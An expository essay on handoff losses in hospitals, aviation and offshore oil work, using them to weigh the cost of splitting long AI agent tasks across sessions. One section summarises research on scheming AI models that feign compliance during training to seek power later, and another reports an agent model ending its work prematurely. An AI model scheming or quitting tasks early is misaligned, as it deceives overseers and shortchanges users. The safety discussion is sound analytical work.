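# Shift-change handoffs in medicine, aviation and software as evidence on the cost of splitting long work

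## What a handoff is and what it can cost

In a handoff, one worker passes responsibility for unfinished work, along with information about it, to the next. Nurses hand off their patients at the end of a shift, air traffic controllers hand off a sector full of aircraft, and programmers who resign hand off their unfinished code. The worker who leaves the task is the sender, the worker who takes it over is the receiver, and a series of workers who carry one task forward in turn is a chain. Researchers have studied handoffs most closely in hospitals, where forgetting a detail can injure someone, but also in aviation, industrial plants and software companies. Developers of AI agents (AI models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) now build chains too, in which each run of the agent does part of a long job. The older research is therefore relevant to how much long work suffers when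 no single worker does all of it.

Medical definitions of a handoff usually include more than the exchange of information. *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a US government handbook for nurses, defines a handoff as a transfer of information "along with authority and responsibility", with a chance for the receiver to ask questions. Authority is the right to decide, for example to change a dose. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the result. Either can fail to transfer even when all the information does. *Tool: Handoff*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), requires the sender to know that the receiver is aware of taking over. This can be difficult. In a study cited in the nursing handbook, only 23 percent of physicians could correctly identify the nurse in charge of their patient, and only 42 percent of nurses could identify the physician.

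Researchers also disagree about what a handoff is for. A review of nearly 400 articles, summarized on AHRQ's patient safety site, PSNet, distinguished seven functions of handoffs and found no consensus on which is primary. One is passing on information. Another, listed in Relias Media's *Researchers provide new template for more effective handoffs*, is exposing mistaken assumptions by talking them through. Cohen, Hilligoss and Kajdacsy-Balla Amaral (2012) go further in *A handoff is not a telegram*, arguing that sender and receiver build an understanding of the patient together. If they are right, a written note is a poor substitute for a conversation because it doesn't let the receiver ask questions.

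Several arrangements resemble a handoff without being one. In delegation, the first worker stays responsible for the whole task and gets the result back. A surgeon who sends a junior colleague to arrange a scan, for example, is still responsible for the patient. In a parallel division of labor, four programmers each write one module from start to finish, and the difficulty is fitting the modules together. Short breaks are harder to classify, because medical writers often count them as handoffs. *Nursing Handoffs*, a review in the American Journal of Critical Care, includes cover for breaks, and Campbell (2023), in *Clinical handover*, allows the transfer to be temporary. But a nurse who comes back after twenty minutes still remembers the patient. In a chain of handoffs, the sender does not come back, so anything the receiver did not learn is lost unless someone can reconstruct it.

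People mostly split long work because they have to. Workers tire, patients and oil platforms need watching day and night, and employees resign. Limits on the working hours of residents (doctors in training) reduce their fatigue but require another doctor to take over, and AHRQ PSNet names those limits as one of two recent reasons for the attention to handoffs. Specialization adds more handoffs. The nursing handbook reports a mean of 4.8 handoffs per case in operating rooms, and says that some nursing units transfer or discharge 40 to 70 percent of their patients every day. Hospitals accept the extra transfers because they expect the specialist's care to justify them.

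A handoff can cause five kinds of loss:

- The sender leaves out a fact or the receiver forgets it, and over several handoffs the omissions accumulate.
- A step that was half done stays half done, as when one maintenance shift took screws out of the tail of Continental Express Flight 2574 in 1991 and the next shift did not put them back.
- A receiver who takes over a live situation, such as moving air traffic, has to rebuild a mental picture of it and may make mistakes in the meantime.
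- Familiarity with a patient or a body of code, much of which nobody ever wrote down, leaves with the sender.
- The work stands still until the receiver is available, and then for the receiver's orientation time, the time a newcomer needs before doing anything useful.

Against these stand two possible gains:

- A rested worker replaces a tired one.
- The receiver may notice an error that the sender had missed, which is known as fresh-eyes detection.

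A better form or checklist helps with some of these losses more than others. It can pass on more facts and flag the half-finished step, but it can do much less to preserve familiarity with the work, and it may lengthen the wait.

### Continuity cost and net effect

The cost of a handoff depends on what it is compared with. The continuity cost is the quality, safety or time lost compared with one worker who carries on unimpaired. The net effect is the difference from what the original worker would really have done, given their tiredness and blind spots.

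An invented example shows how much the continuity cost and the net effect of a handoff can differ. A technician has 400 rivets to inspect overnight. She would miss 2 defects if she stayed as alert at five in the morning as she was at nine in the evening, but she would tire and miss 8. Her employer instead has her hand the job to a colleague at one o'clock. He is fresh, but her notes do not make clear which rows she examined closely and which she only glanced at, and between them they miss 8. That is four times as many as one worker who never tired would miss, so the continuity cost is 6 missed defects. The net effect is zero, because the technician would also have missed 8 if she had worked the whole night alone.

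The link between the two is simple arithmetic. If both count extra missed defects, then

net effect = continuity cost − harm that the original worker's impairment would have done.

Here the net effect is 6 − 6 = 0. If the job were short enough that the technician never got tired, the same poor notes would add 6 misses with nothing to offset them, for a net effect of 6. If she were instead already exhausted when she started and would have missed 12, the same handoff, with equally poor notes, would have prevented 4 misses.

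Most studies of human workers try to measure the net effect of a handoff, which combines the harm from lost continuity with the benefits of rest and fresh eyes. A typical hospital study compares patients whose doctor changed with patients whose doctor stayed, and the doctors who stayed had already worked for hours. A finding of "no difference" is therefore compatible with a large harm from lost continuity that rest and fresh eyes happened to cancel. A finding of harm can also understate the effect of lost continuity, because rest and fresh eyes may have offset some of it. The net effect is still the right number for a hospital manager drawing up a rota, who has to choose between real doctors, but it can mislead anyone who applies it to workers who tire less or in a different way.

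Studies of handoff protocols compare better handoffs with ordinary ones. The best-known example is *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), which followed nine hospitals before and after they trained residents in I-PASS, a standard way of handing off patients. Medical errors fell, which is good evidence that some of the harm from ordinary handoffs was avoidable. But because residents handed off patients in both periods, the study cannot show how patients would have fared with no handoff at all.

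### Why AI developers split long tasks

An AI model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, the documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to working memory and gives its size as 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the current models. A session is one run of an AI agent, which begins with no memory of earlier runs except what is written down for it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* instead uses "session" to mean the stored log of events. The harness is the software around the model that starts its sessions, passes work between them and stores files. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also includes the model's tools and guardrails in the harness. An agent may also delegate by starting a subagent to do one piece of work in a fresh context window. That is a handoff only if the first agent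 gives up the task.

The simplest reason to split AI work is that it does not fit in one context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) says that most complex projects need more than one window, and compares the resulting sessions to engineers on shifts who remember nothing of the shift before. According to Anthropic's documentation, accuracy and recall also get worse as the text in the window grows, a problem it calls "context rot". *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test called Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered, and these failures showed no clear correlation with the window filling up. Restarts may therefore still be useful even with larger windows.

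When an agent's context window fills up, the harness has two main options. With compaction, it replaces the earlier conversation with a summary and the same agent continues. With a reset, it clears the window and starts a new agent with a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. A reset is a full handoff. Compaction is a borderline case because no new agent takes over, but details are lost much as they would be in a handoff.

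Experience with resets illustrates the net effect. Engineers at Anthropic found that one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it treated as its limit. Compaction did not fix this. Resets did, and the engineers came to regard them as essential, although they added complexity, token use and delay. The next model they used, Claude Opus 4.5, had largely stopped finishing early, so they dropped the resets and ran the agents as one continuous session. A reset may have disrupted continuity just as much with the newer model, but the agent now worked well enough without one that the handoff was no longer worthwhile.

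Another argument for short sessions comes from AI safety research, and it would apply even if context windows were unlimited. Developers train models largely by rewarding some behavior and penalizing other behavior. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines an "episode" as the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about the consequences of its actions. Carlsmith is concerned about schemers, models that would play along during training to gain power for themselves or other AIs later. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode. Training puts no direct pressure on a model to have such a goal, and it penalizes the goal whenever it reduces the model's reward within the episode. In Carlsmith's example, a model with five minutes to solve a math problem would score badly if it spent them writing an appeal for someone to solve it in the next century. This is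 only partly reassuring, because a model might acquire long-term goals anyway, and it becomes less reassuring as episodes get longer.

Carlsmith thinks that in many cases long work does not require AIs with long-term goals. He imagines a person who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. The person asks an AI for a plan and then for each next step, and the AI cares only about the reward for the step it is proposing. If the person can recognize a good step, even without being able to invent one, the steps may lead to the distant goal although the AI never aimed at it for its own sake. Carlsmith suggests that such an AI may be best thought of as a succession of distinct agents, which corresponds to a chain of human workers with a person checking every link.

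The argument depends on short episodes, but a short session can be part of a longer episode. If developers reward each session according to how the whole project turned out, training pushes the model to pursue the success of the whole project, however often the harness wipes its memory. The long-term goal also remains in the system when the work is split. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a harness that breaks a long request into subtasks, so that the model works on one small goal at a time. The harness keeps the user's original request, and every subtask has to serve it. This design is meant to stop the agent from being overloaded or drifting from the task. Whether it also makes the model less inclined to form long-term goals depends on how the model was trained.

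Carlsmith himself lists several grounds for pessimism. Some of the most important tasks may be too hard for people to check. Developers may not control their models' goals well enough to keep them short-term. A powerful short-term system may be fairly easy to turn into a dangerous long-term one. And the method may not be competitive with training AIs on long horizons directly. The evidence on handoffs is relevant only to the fourth. If every change of session substantially lowers quality or slows the work, a developer who relies on short sessions will fall behind one who does not, and will be under pressure to give them up.

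## Information lost between workers, and structured protocols such as I-PASS

Forgotten facts are the easiest loss to measure because an experimenter can choose the facts in advance. In *An experimental comparison of handover methods* (2007), Bhabra and colleagues passed 20 facts about each of 12 fictional patients through five successive handoffs. They randomly assigned residents to one of three methods, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Psst! Pass it on…How a kid's game can mold good handoffs* (2011). When residents only talked, 2.5 percent of the facts remained at the end. When they took notes as they listened, 85.5 percent remained, and when they used a printed sheet that listed every fact, 99 percent remained.

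Two of the same researchers had already tried this with nursing handoffs in *Pilot study to show the loss of important data in nursing handover* (Pothier et al., 2005). According to *Clinical Handover Literature Review* (Wong, Yee and Turner, 2008), speech alone had lost everything after three handoffs, note-taking kept 31 percent after five, and a typed sheet lost very little. Both experiments rank the three methods in the same order, but their figures for note-taking differ widely, which matters when extrapolating to a longer chain.

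### From five handoffs to fifty

Suppose every handoff keeps the same fraction *r* of the facts that reach it, so that *r*ⁿ of the original facts remain after *n* handoffs. In the 2007 experiment, 0.855 of the facts remained after five handoffs with note-taking, so *r* is the fifth root of 0.855, or about 0.969. At that rate, about 21% of the facts would remain after fifty handoffs (0.855¹⁰ ≈ 0.21).

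| Method | Left after 5 handoffs | Implied share kept per handoff | Projected after 50 handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech alone (2007) | 2.5% | 48% | practically nothing |
| Speech and notes (2007) | 85.5% | 96.9% | 21% |
| Printed sheet (2007) | 99% | 99.8% | 90% |
| Speech and notes (2005 pilot) | 31% | 79% | practically nothing |

A loss of 3 percent per handoff compounds into a large loss over a long chain. However, the last row shows that the projection is unreliable. The same method is projected to leave a fifth of the facts after fifty handoffs in one exercise and none in a similar one.

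The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because some facts are easier to remember or copy than others. The hard ones are lost early, and the facts that survive the first few handoffs are likely to survive the next few. With the printed sheet, about 2 of the 240 facts were lost. If somebody misread those two at the first handoff and everyone copied the rest correctly, the chain would still have 99 percent of the facts after fifty handoffs, rather than the 90 percent that a constant rate would give.

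Unfamiliar abbreviations could also speed up the loss. A 2008 audit of children's wards by Shepherd and colleagues, summarized by Wong and colleagues, found that only 14 to 20 percent of the abbreviations in handoff notes appeared in a standard medical dictionary, and that doctors elsewhere often did not recognize them. Such notes may work well among colleagues but fail abruptly when an outsider joins the chain of handoffs.

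Unlike receivers in the experiments, real receivers can also look things up. When Sexton and colleagues analyzed 23 nursing handoffs on an Australian ward in 2004, only about 6 percent of the content was material that the existing records had no place for. A nurse who forgets a blood pressure reading can usually find it again. But facts change, so an accurately copied sheet can still be out of date. Arora and colleagues (2007) compared residents' handoff notes with the medication lists in 165 patients' charts and found discrepancies in 27 percent of the medication entries. Of the errors, 63 percent persisted beyond the first day. More than half of the discrepancies could have caused moderate or severe harm.

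### Deciding what to pass on

Doctors on a ward have to choose what to include in a handoff, and they seem to lose much more information at that stage than in passing along a finished sheet like the one in the 2007 experiment. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, analyzed a simulation in which 30 doctors in Geneva handed off their patients partway through a night shift. Only two had ever been trained in handoffs. The group passed on 52 percent of the content that three senior doctors had agreed was essential. Supervisors, with six and a half more years of experience on average, did no better than residents.

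About 63 percent of what the doctors passed on was not on the experts' list of essential information. Longer handoffs were more complete, but they gave the receiver more to sift through. The 52 percent is a rough figure because experts disagree about what is essential. Still, it makes the 99 percent for the printed sheet look like a best case that depends on somebody having written a complete sheet and kept it current.

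Handoffs often lose information, but most of these gaps do no visible harm. In a 2007 study of three Australian emergency departments by Ye and colleagues, also included in the review by Wong and colleagues, some required information was missing in 15.4 percent of cases. The gap affected the patient's care in 30 percent of those cases, or about one in twenty overall, and the researchers recorded no adverse medical events. On a children's ward in the United States, Borowitz and colleagues (2008) collected 158 surveys from residents after nights on call. In 31 percent of the surveys, residents reported that something had happened that they were not adequately prepared for, and the previous shift could have anticipated most of these events.

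### What senders believe they have conveyed

A sender who knew what the receiver had missed could repeat it. Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) tested whether senders do know in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*. They interviewed interns (first-year residents) at a children's hospital in Chicago about handoffs of 72 patients. Each sender predicted what the receiver would name as the most important information about each patient, and the researchers then asked the receiver. In 60 percent of cases, the most important item had not reached the receiver, although the sender believed it had. Both sides nonetheless rated the handoffs highly.

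The test is strict, because a receiver might have heard a fact but ranked it below another, which is more a disagreement about priorities than a loss of information. But a handoff should also convey priorities, and the interns could consult their written notes during the interviews. Senders and receivers also disagreed about the reasons behind 60 percent of the items.

Chang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to egocentric thinking. Speakers know what they mean and find it hard to imagine hearing their words without that knowledge. "It's very difficult for us to gauge how well we are understood," Boaz Keysar, a psychologist on the team, said in UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital*. If they are right, asking speakers to be more careful will not help much, because they already think they have been clear.

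Receivers got 65 percent of the tasks and 69 percent of the advice about what to do if something happened, but only 38 percent of the background knowledge about the patient. A receiver can act on "check the potassium at ten" without understanding the case. Background knowledge is harder to remember because its use only becomes clear later, if at all.

### How I-PASS works

I-PASS, which Amy Starmer and colleagues developed in 2011, divides a handoff into five parts in a fixed order. The table shows them for an invented case in which the evening doctor hands over a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia and a weak heart to the night doctor.

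| Part | What it contains | The invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is and how urgently she needs attention | Stable now, but she could get worse overnight |
| Patient summary | Why she came in, what has happened since, the current assessment and plan | She came in yesterday with fever and cough. The X-ray showed pneumonia. On antibiotics her fever is falling, and she needs a little oxygen. She also has heart failure. |
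| Action list | What the receiver has to do, and when | Check her potassium result at ten. Examine her at midnight. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and what to do then | If her blood pressure falls, give only a small amount of fluid and examine her again, because her heart can't cope with more. If she needs much more oxygen, order an X-ray and call the senior doctor. |
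| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver sums up the case aloud, and the sender corrects any mistakes | The night doctor repeats the two tasks and the plan for oxygen but leaves out the limit on fluid. The evening doctor notices and repeats it. |

The final step corrects the overconfidence that Chang and colleagues found. Without it, the evening doctor would have gone home sure that she had mentioned the fluid, which was true, but without checking that the receiver had understood. The contingency plan may also help by turning background knowledge, which often fails to get across, into advice, which receivers in Chicago picked up more often. For example, "She has heart failure" becomes "If her pressure falls, give little fluid."

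Without prompting, doctors often leave out contingency plans and rarely summarize or repeat back what they have heard. In the Geneva simulation, 54 percent of handoffs contained no contingency plan, and Huber and colleagues found only one doctor who summed up what he or she had heard, for a single patient. Maughan and colleagues observed more than a hundred handoffs in an emergency department, and receivers repeated details back in 6 percent of them, according to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions.

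### The nine-hospital study

The main evidence that I-PASS protects patients is *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, a study by Starmer and colleagues on children's wards at teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada between 2011 and 2013. They counted errors at each hospital for six months, introduced the program over the next six, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year as the first count. The counts covered 10,740 admissions.

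Research nurses searched patients' records and incident reports, and collected reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the program. Medical errors fell by 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harms a patient, fell by 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions.

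The results varied a good deal between hospitals:

| Hospital | Errors per 100 admissions before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 29.8 | −45% |
| 2 | 25.9 | 15.7 | −39% |
| 3 | 56.3 | 39.8 | −29% |
| 4 | 16.2 | 9.5 | −42% |
| 5 | 22.1 | 26.0 | +18% |
| 6 | 14.4 | 10.3 | −28% |
| 7 | 19.0 | 20.2 | +6% |
| 8 | 20.8 | 16.6 | −20% |
| 9 | 10.8 | 7.9 | −27% |

The changes at hospitals 5, 7 and 8 were not statistically significant. Hospitals 1 and 3, which started with by far the most errors, account for much of the average improvement. Without them, the rate for the other seven falls from 17.3 to 15.1, a drop of 13 percent instead of 23 percent. Unusually high rates tend to come down by themselves, so some of the improvement at those two hospitals may have been luck. Luck can't explain all of the overall improvement, because hospital 4 began with few errors and still cut them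 by two fifths.

The program did not slow the residents down. They spent 2.4 minutes per patient on a spoken handoff before it and 2.5 minutes after, and the time they spent with patients and at the computer hardly changed. Children's intensive care units in Argentina also adopted I-PASS without needing more time per patient, according to *One chance to get it right*. Handoffs have taken longer under other programs. In *Impact of Education on Trauma Patients’ Handover Quality* (2019), training and a checklist raised the time per patient from 1.22 to 1.58 minutes, but the share of patients whom doctors left out of the handoff fell from 18 to 6 percent, which seems worth the extra 22 seconds.

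### Did bad handoffs cause the errors that I-PASS prevented?

A drop in errors after a better protocol is introduced shows that handoffs caused errors only if the program caused the drop, it did so by improving handoffs, and the errors that disappeared had been caused by handoffs. Each of these assumptions is open to some doubt.

The nine hospitals had no comparison group that went without the program over the same period, so any other improvement, such as new software or better staffing, would look like an effect of I-PASS. The research nurses knew which period they were in, and so did the residents whose error reports they collected. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot definitively establish cause, but they offer some good evidence. They introduced the program in three staggered waves, which makes a single outside event a less likely explanation. The rate of non-preventable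 adverse events also stayed about the same, at 3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions. That rate should have fallen too if the nurses had searched less thoroughly after the program began.

That comparison is less useful for deciding whether better handoffs caused the reduction in harm. General vigilance would also reduce preventable harm without affecting unpreventable harm, and the program did a lot to encourage vigilance. It included a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handoffs, role-playing, a computer course, and a campaign with a logo and posters. It also trained senior doctors, who then watched residents and gave them feedback. A resident who learned to speak up in the workshop may prevent errors hours away from any shift change. The researchers could not tell which parts of the program mattered.

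The detailed results only partly fit the handoff explanation. Written and spoken handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Diagnostic errors dropped from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, which makes sense if receivers understood their patients better. Medication errors, about half of the total at the start, did not change significantly, although wrong medication lists are a well-documented problem in handoff notes. The largest share of the improvement, about 40 percent, came from errors that the researchers labeled "other and multifactorial", which are hard to connect to handoffs.

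Even if better handoffs accounted for the entire drop in errors, some of the errors they prevented may not have been caused by handoffs. Suppose the evening doctor has misread an X-ray. The mistake becomes obvious when the night doctor sums up the case aloud, and they correct it. I-PASS has then prevented an error that the old handoff would have failed to catch but did not cause. Some of the 5.7 errors per 100 admissions that disappeared may be of this kind, and the published figures do not separate them out.

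Hospitals' own investigations link handoffs to harm more directly. Landrigan (2024), in *Mentored Implementation of I-PASS for Better Handoffs and Safer Care*, cites figures from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Communication errors contributed to about two thirds of the most serious incidents, and over half of those errors involved handoffs. Handoffs were therefore one contributing cause among others in somewhat over a third of these incidents. Huber and colleagues overstate this by calling handoffs "responsible" for the whole two thirds. Because the investigations cover only serious incidents, they also cannot show how many equally poor handoffs ended without harm.

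The nine-hospital study is best read as evidence that a program centered on handoffs probably prevented a substantial number of errors, and that poor handoffs had probably caused some of them. It does not give a reliable figure for how many.

### Larger trials and contrary results

A later study introduced I-PASS at 32 hospitals between 2015 and 2017, 12 of them community hospitals, and included many adult wards. Each hospital had outside mentors but much less help from researchers than the first nine hospitals. Starmer, Spector and O'Toole (2022), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, report that the share of observed handoffs with a good summary by the receiver rose from 31 to 83 percent, and the share with a good spoken contingency plan rose from 29 to 78 percent.

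Harm appeared to fall by nearly half, but the evidence for that is weaker than in the first study. According to Landrigan, the researchers asked residents each month to estimate how many patients had come to harm because of a problematic handoff, and 58.6 percent responded. Nobody checked the estimates against patients' records. The estimates fell by 47 percent for both major and minor harm, although the summary of the same report gives 42 percent overall. The study again had no comparison group. Residents who have just learned a new method, and whose seniors are promoting it, may be less likely to blame a handoff when something goes wrong. Harvard Medical School discloses that the lead researchers, Starmer and Landrigan, co-founded a company that sells I-PASS training and hold equity in it.

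The improvement in handoffs seems to last at least a year. A year after the program ended, 72 percent of the physicians who led it at their hospitals still rated handoffs as very good or excellent, down from 85 percent when it ended. Only 41 percent of hospitals were still collecting their own data to check.

Surgeons have reported a less encouraging result. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 handoffs and found that their content improved and stayed better for 18 months, but found no significant change in readmissions or in complications such as urinary infections. This is consistent with the earlier studies, because readmission within 30 or 90 days has many causes, and a doctor's knowledge of the patient on one particular night is a minor one. But it shows that a hospital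 can improve its handoffs without seeing a difference in the outcomes it routinely records.

Gains from structured handoffs tend to look smaller in studies with comparison groups. In *Standardised proformas improve patient handover* (2008), a before-and-after audit of injured patients, a structured form raised the share of data passed on from 73 to 93 percent. *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes* (2021) reports a small pilot that did have a comparison group, in operating rooms where staff changed during surgery. Circulating staff, who work outside the sterile area, left out 14 percent of the information with a checklist and 17 percent without one. Omissions were already fairly rare there, which left less room for improvement. Wong and colleagues also describe a standard format for ambulance crews that did not improve the accuracy of the information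 reaching the emergency department.

Recent research has added breadth more than rigor. Chan, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Communication Tools in Clinical Settings*, reviewed 17 studies of handoff training published since 2015. Twelve were quasi-experiments, typically comparing the same staff before and after a course, and one was a randomized trial. The studies measured outcomes such as completeness, confidence and satisfaction, but the review does not list harm to patients among them. Two audits from Sudan likewise measured how closely doctors followed the I-PASS format. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* (2025) reports that the share of handoffs stating how sick the patient was rose from 22 percent to more than two thirds between the first two rounds. The other audit is *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in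 an Internal Medicine Unit*, by Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues (2026). Both are useful evidence that I-PASS can work in crowded hospitals with few resources, but they do not help to establish how much harm handoffs do.

### Handoff notes drafted by language models

If doctors leave out half of what matters in a handoff, software that reads the whole record might do better. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, with 1,600 patients moving from an emergency department to a hospital ward. On a five-point scale, the model's notes scored 4.04 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, while doctors' notes scored 4.36 and 4.50. The evaluation found no critical risk to patients. Hartman works for Abstractive Health, which has an obvious interest in the result, although the doctors' notes scored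 higher. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the gap may well have closed.

Later studies have examined the text of the summaries more closely. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) checked summaries of 100 emergency visits by two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for inaccuracies and invented statements. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians compared one-sentence summaries by a model and by a doctor for 99 patients without knowing which was which. Blinding matters because doctors may have strong feelings about being replaced, which could bias their judgments either way.

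All three studies grade the note, so they cannot show what the receiver understood after reading it, which is where the interns in Chicago went wrong. A model can also draft from only what somebody has entered in the record. If the evening doctor has a vague worry about a patient and has not written it down, the model cannot include it, but she might mention it in conversation, particularly if the night doctor asks. A hospital could use the typing time saved by drafted notes for that conversation. If it replaced the conversation with the notes, it would lose the receiver's summary as well.

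## Unfinished work left between shifts: Flight 2574 and Piper Alpha

A receiver can often look up a forgotten fact, but a half-finished repair can be harder to discover. A panel with its screws missing may look the same as one that nobody has touched, and if the mechanic who took out the screws wrote nothing down, the work record looks the same too. The receiver then has no reason to suspect that the actual state of the work differs from its recorded state. The crash of Continental Express Flight 2574 in 1991 and the destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 both involved a mismatch of this kind.

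### Flight 2574

Continental Express planned to replace two deice boots on an Embraer 120 in Houston on the night of September 10, 1991. The boots are rubber strips that keep ice off the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. On this type of plane, the stabilizer sits on top of the fin, about 20 feet above the ground. To change a boot, mechanics must remove the whole front edge of the stabilizer on that side. About 47 screws hold it on from above and about 47 from below.

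The main source for what followed is *In-Flight Structural Breakup, Britt Airways, Inc. dba Continental Express Flight 2574*, the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose investigators interviewed the maintenance staff.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 21:00 | An evening supervisor told a mechanic to start on both boots. The job belonged to the night shift, which began at 22:30, and he wanted to help with its workload. He did not hand out the work cards, on which mechanics record unfinished work, because they were in the night shift's package. |
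| 21:30 to 22:30 | Two mechanics worked on the right side. An inspector with time to spare volunteered to help. He climbed onto the tail, took out the upper screws on the right, then walked across and took out the 47 on the left. |
| About 22:00 | The night supervisor asked whether anyone had started on the left side. He put the question to another evening supervisor, who was busy with a different plane. That supervisor looked up at the tail and answered "No." The night supervisor decided to leave the left boot for another night. |
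| 22:05 | The night inspector, who had arrived early, read the inspectors' turnover sheet. It had no entry for the plane yet. |
| 22:30 | The evening inspector wrote on the sheet that he had helped remove the deice boots, and went home. |
| 22:30 | A mechanic reported on the work to the busy supervisor, who sent him to brief a night mechanic. The night supervisor gave the job to other people. |
| Overnight | Staff pushed the plane outside to make room for another and refitted the right side in the dark. An inspector on top of the tail did not notice that the left side had no upper screws. |
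| Before 07:00 | The night supervisor checked the back of the card for the left boot. It was blank, so he released the plane. |

The first flight of the morning was uneventful, apart from vibrations that one passenger reported after the accident. On the return flight the plane descended at 260 knots, compared with a top speed of 216 knots on the way out. The airflow probably bent the loose front edge downward until it tore off. The plane pitched down and broke up, and all 14 people on board died.

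According to *Continental Express Flight 2574, N33701*, an account by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, nobody told the night mechanics about the screws on the left. The interviews make this less certain. An evening mechanic recalled telling a night mechanic that the top screws were out on the left side, and the night mechanic was not sure whether he had heard this. He said he told a colleague about the job, but the colleague did not remember it. People did talk, but mostly to someone who was not responsible for the plane, and the evening supervisor who was responsible for it went home without briefing anyone.

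The night shift also had physical evidence of the unfinished work. The inspector had left the upper screws from both sides in a bag on the lift. The mechanic who refitted the right side used screws from the lift along with new ones and had about a dozen left over, which didn't seem odd to him because he had replaced many damaged screws. Some of the left-side screws had probably gone into the right side, which would have made the surplus less alarming.

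### Piper Alpha

The Piper Alpha platform produced oil and gas in the North Sea. Two pumps, A and B, pushed condensate, a flammable liquid that is mostly propane, into the oil pipeline. One pump ran while the other stood in reserve. Staff controlled maintenance through permits to work, each authorizing one job. They issued all permits from a central point so that a job would not conflict with other work in progress (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

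On July 6, 1988, pump A had two permits. One was for repairs to its motor coupling, which had not begun. The other was for its relief valve, which opens if the pressure gets too high. Maintenance workers had removed the valve and almost certainly covered the open pipe with a metal plate called a blind flange. When the day shift ended, no crane was available to lift the valve back into place, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. The maintenance supervisor took the valve's permit to the control room and found the operators deep in conversation. He wrote "SUSP" (suspended) on it and left it on the desk.

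The night operators heard about the pump repair but not about the valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve. These findings come from Lord Cullen's official inquiry, as summarized in the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005). The permits for the two jobs did not refer to each other. According to the case history, one was probably in the control room and the other in the safety office. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, place the suspended permits in the safety office, where staff filed them by trade, not location. Either way, an operator who looked up the pump would probably not have found the valve permit. He also could not see that the valve was missing, because it belonged one floor up, about 15 meters away.

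At about 21:45 pump B stopped, and the operators could not restart it. As far as they knew, pump A was in working order, since nobody had started to repair it, so bringing it back into service would have been reasonable. The first explosion came at about 22:00.

The inquiry inferred that the operators tried to start pump A and that condensate then leaked from the plate. Most of the physical evidence sank, and no senior manager on the platform survived. The inquiry concluded that the most likely cause was a leak of as little as 30 kilograms of condensate through the plate, which nobody had fully tightened. It could rule out few of the alternatives, but Macleod and Richardson describe many of them as extremely improbable because they required several unlikely events, for which there was no evidence.

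Even if the inference is right, the failed handoff explains the first explosion much better than it explains the death toll of 167. Oil from other platforms fed the fire, and the operators had left Piper Alpha's fire pumps on manual control to protect divers, so nobody could start them once smoke cut off access. Many people died in the accommodation block while waiting for instructions. The energy secretary told Parliament that Cullen thought an order to escape by any means might have saved a significant number of them (Hansard, 1990).

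The crucial information may also have been lost before the operators changed shift. The maintenance supervisor did not tell the day operators that the valve was still missing. Unless one of them read the permit on the desk, they could not have told the night shift about it, however good the handover. In *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield*, Wilkinson and Lardner (2013) complain that safety work focuses too much on handovers between shifts and neglects communication within a shift, which failed first here.

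### What would have stopped each accident?

A single record, conversation, tag or inspection might have prevented each accident. The table gives a judgment on each of these measures, assuming everything else had happened as it did.

| Safeguard | Flight 2574 | Piper Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Very likely, if the card for the left boot had mentioned the screws | Probably, if the pump's permit had mentioned the valve |
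| Conversation | Very likely, if the evening inspector had told the night inspector or supervisor about the screws | Probably, if the maintenance supervisor had told the operators and they had told the night shift |
| Tag or lock | Probably, if a tag on the left side had been visible from the ground | Very likely, if only the valve team could have unlocked the pump |
| Inspection | Uncertain, because an inspector might have checked only the right side | Probably, if someone had tested the plate for leaks or visited the valve before the restart |

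The card was probably the best place to record the unfinished work on Flight 2574, because the night supervisor looked at it before he released the plane. A fuller entry on the inspectors' turnover sheet would not have helped the night inspector, who had already read the sheet. The NTSB thought a spoken report from the evening inspector to the night inspector would most likely have prevented the accident too. But a conversation only helps if the sender knows the facts. The night supervisor asked the right question and got a wrong answer. If he had repeated the answer back, as receivers do in I-PASS, the other supervisor would have confirmed it.

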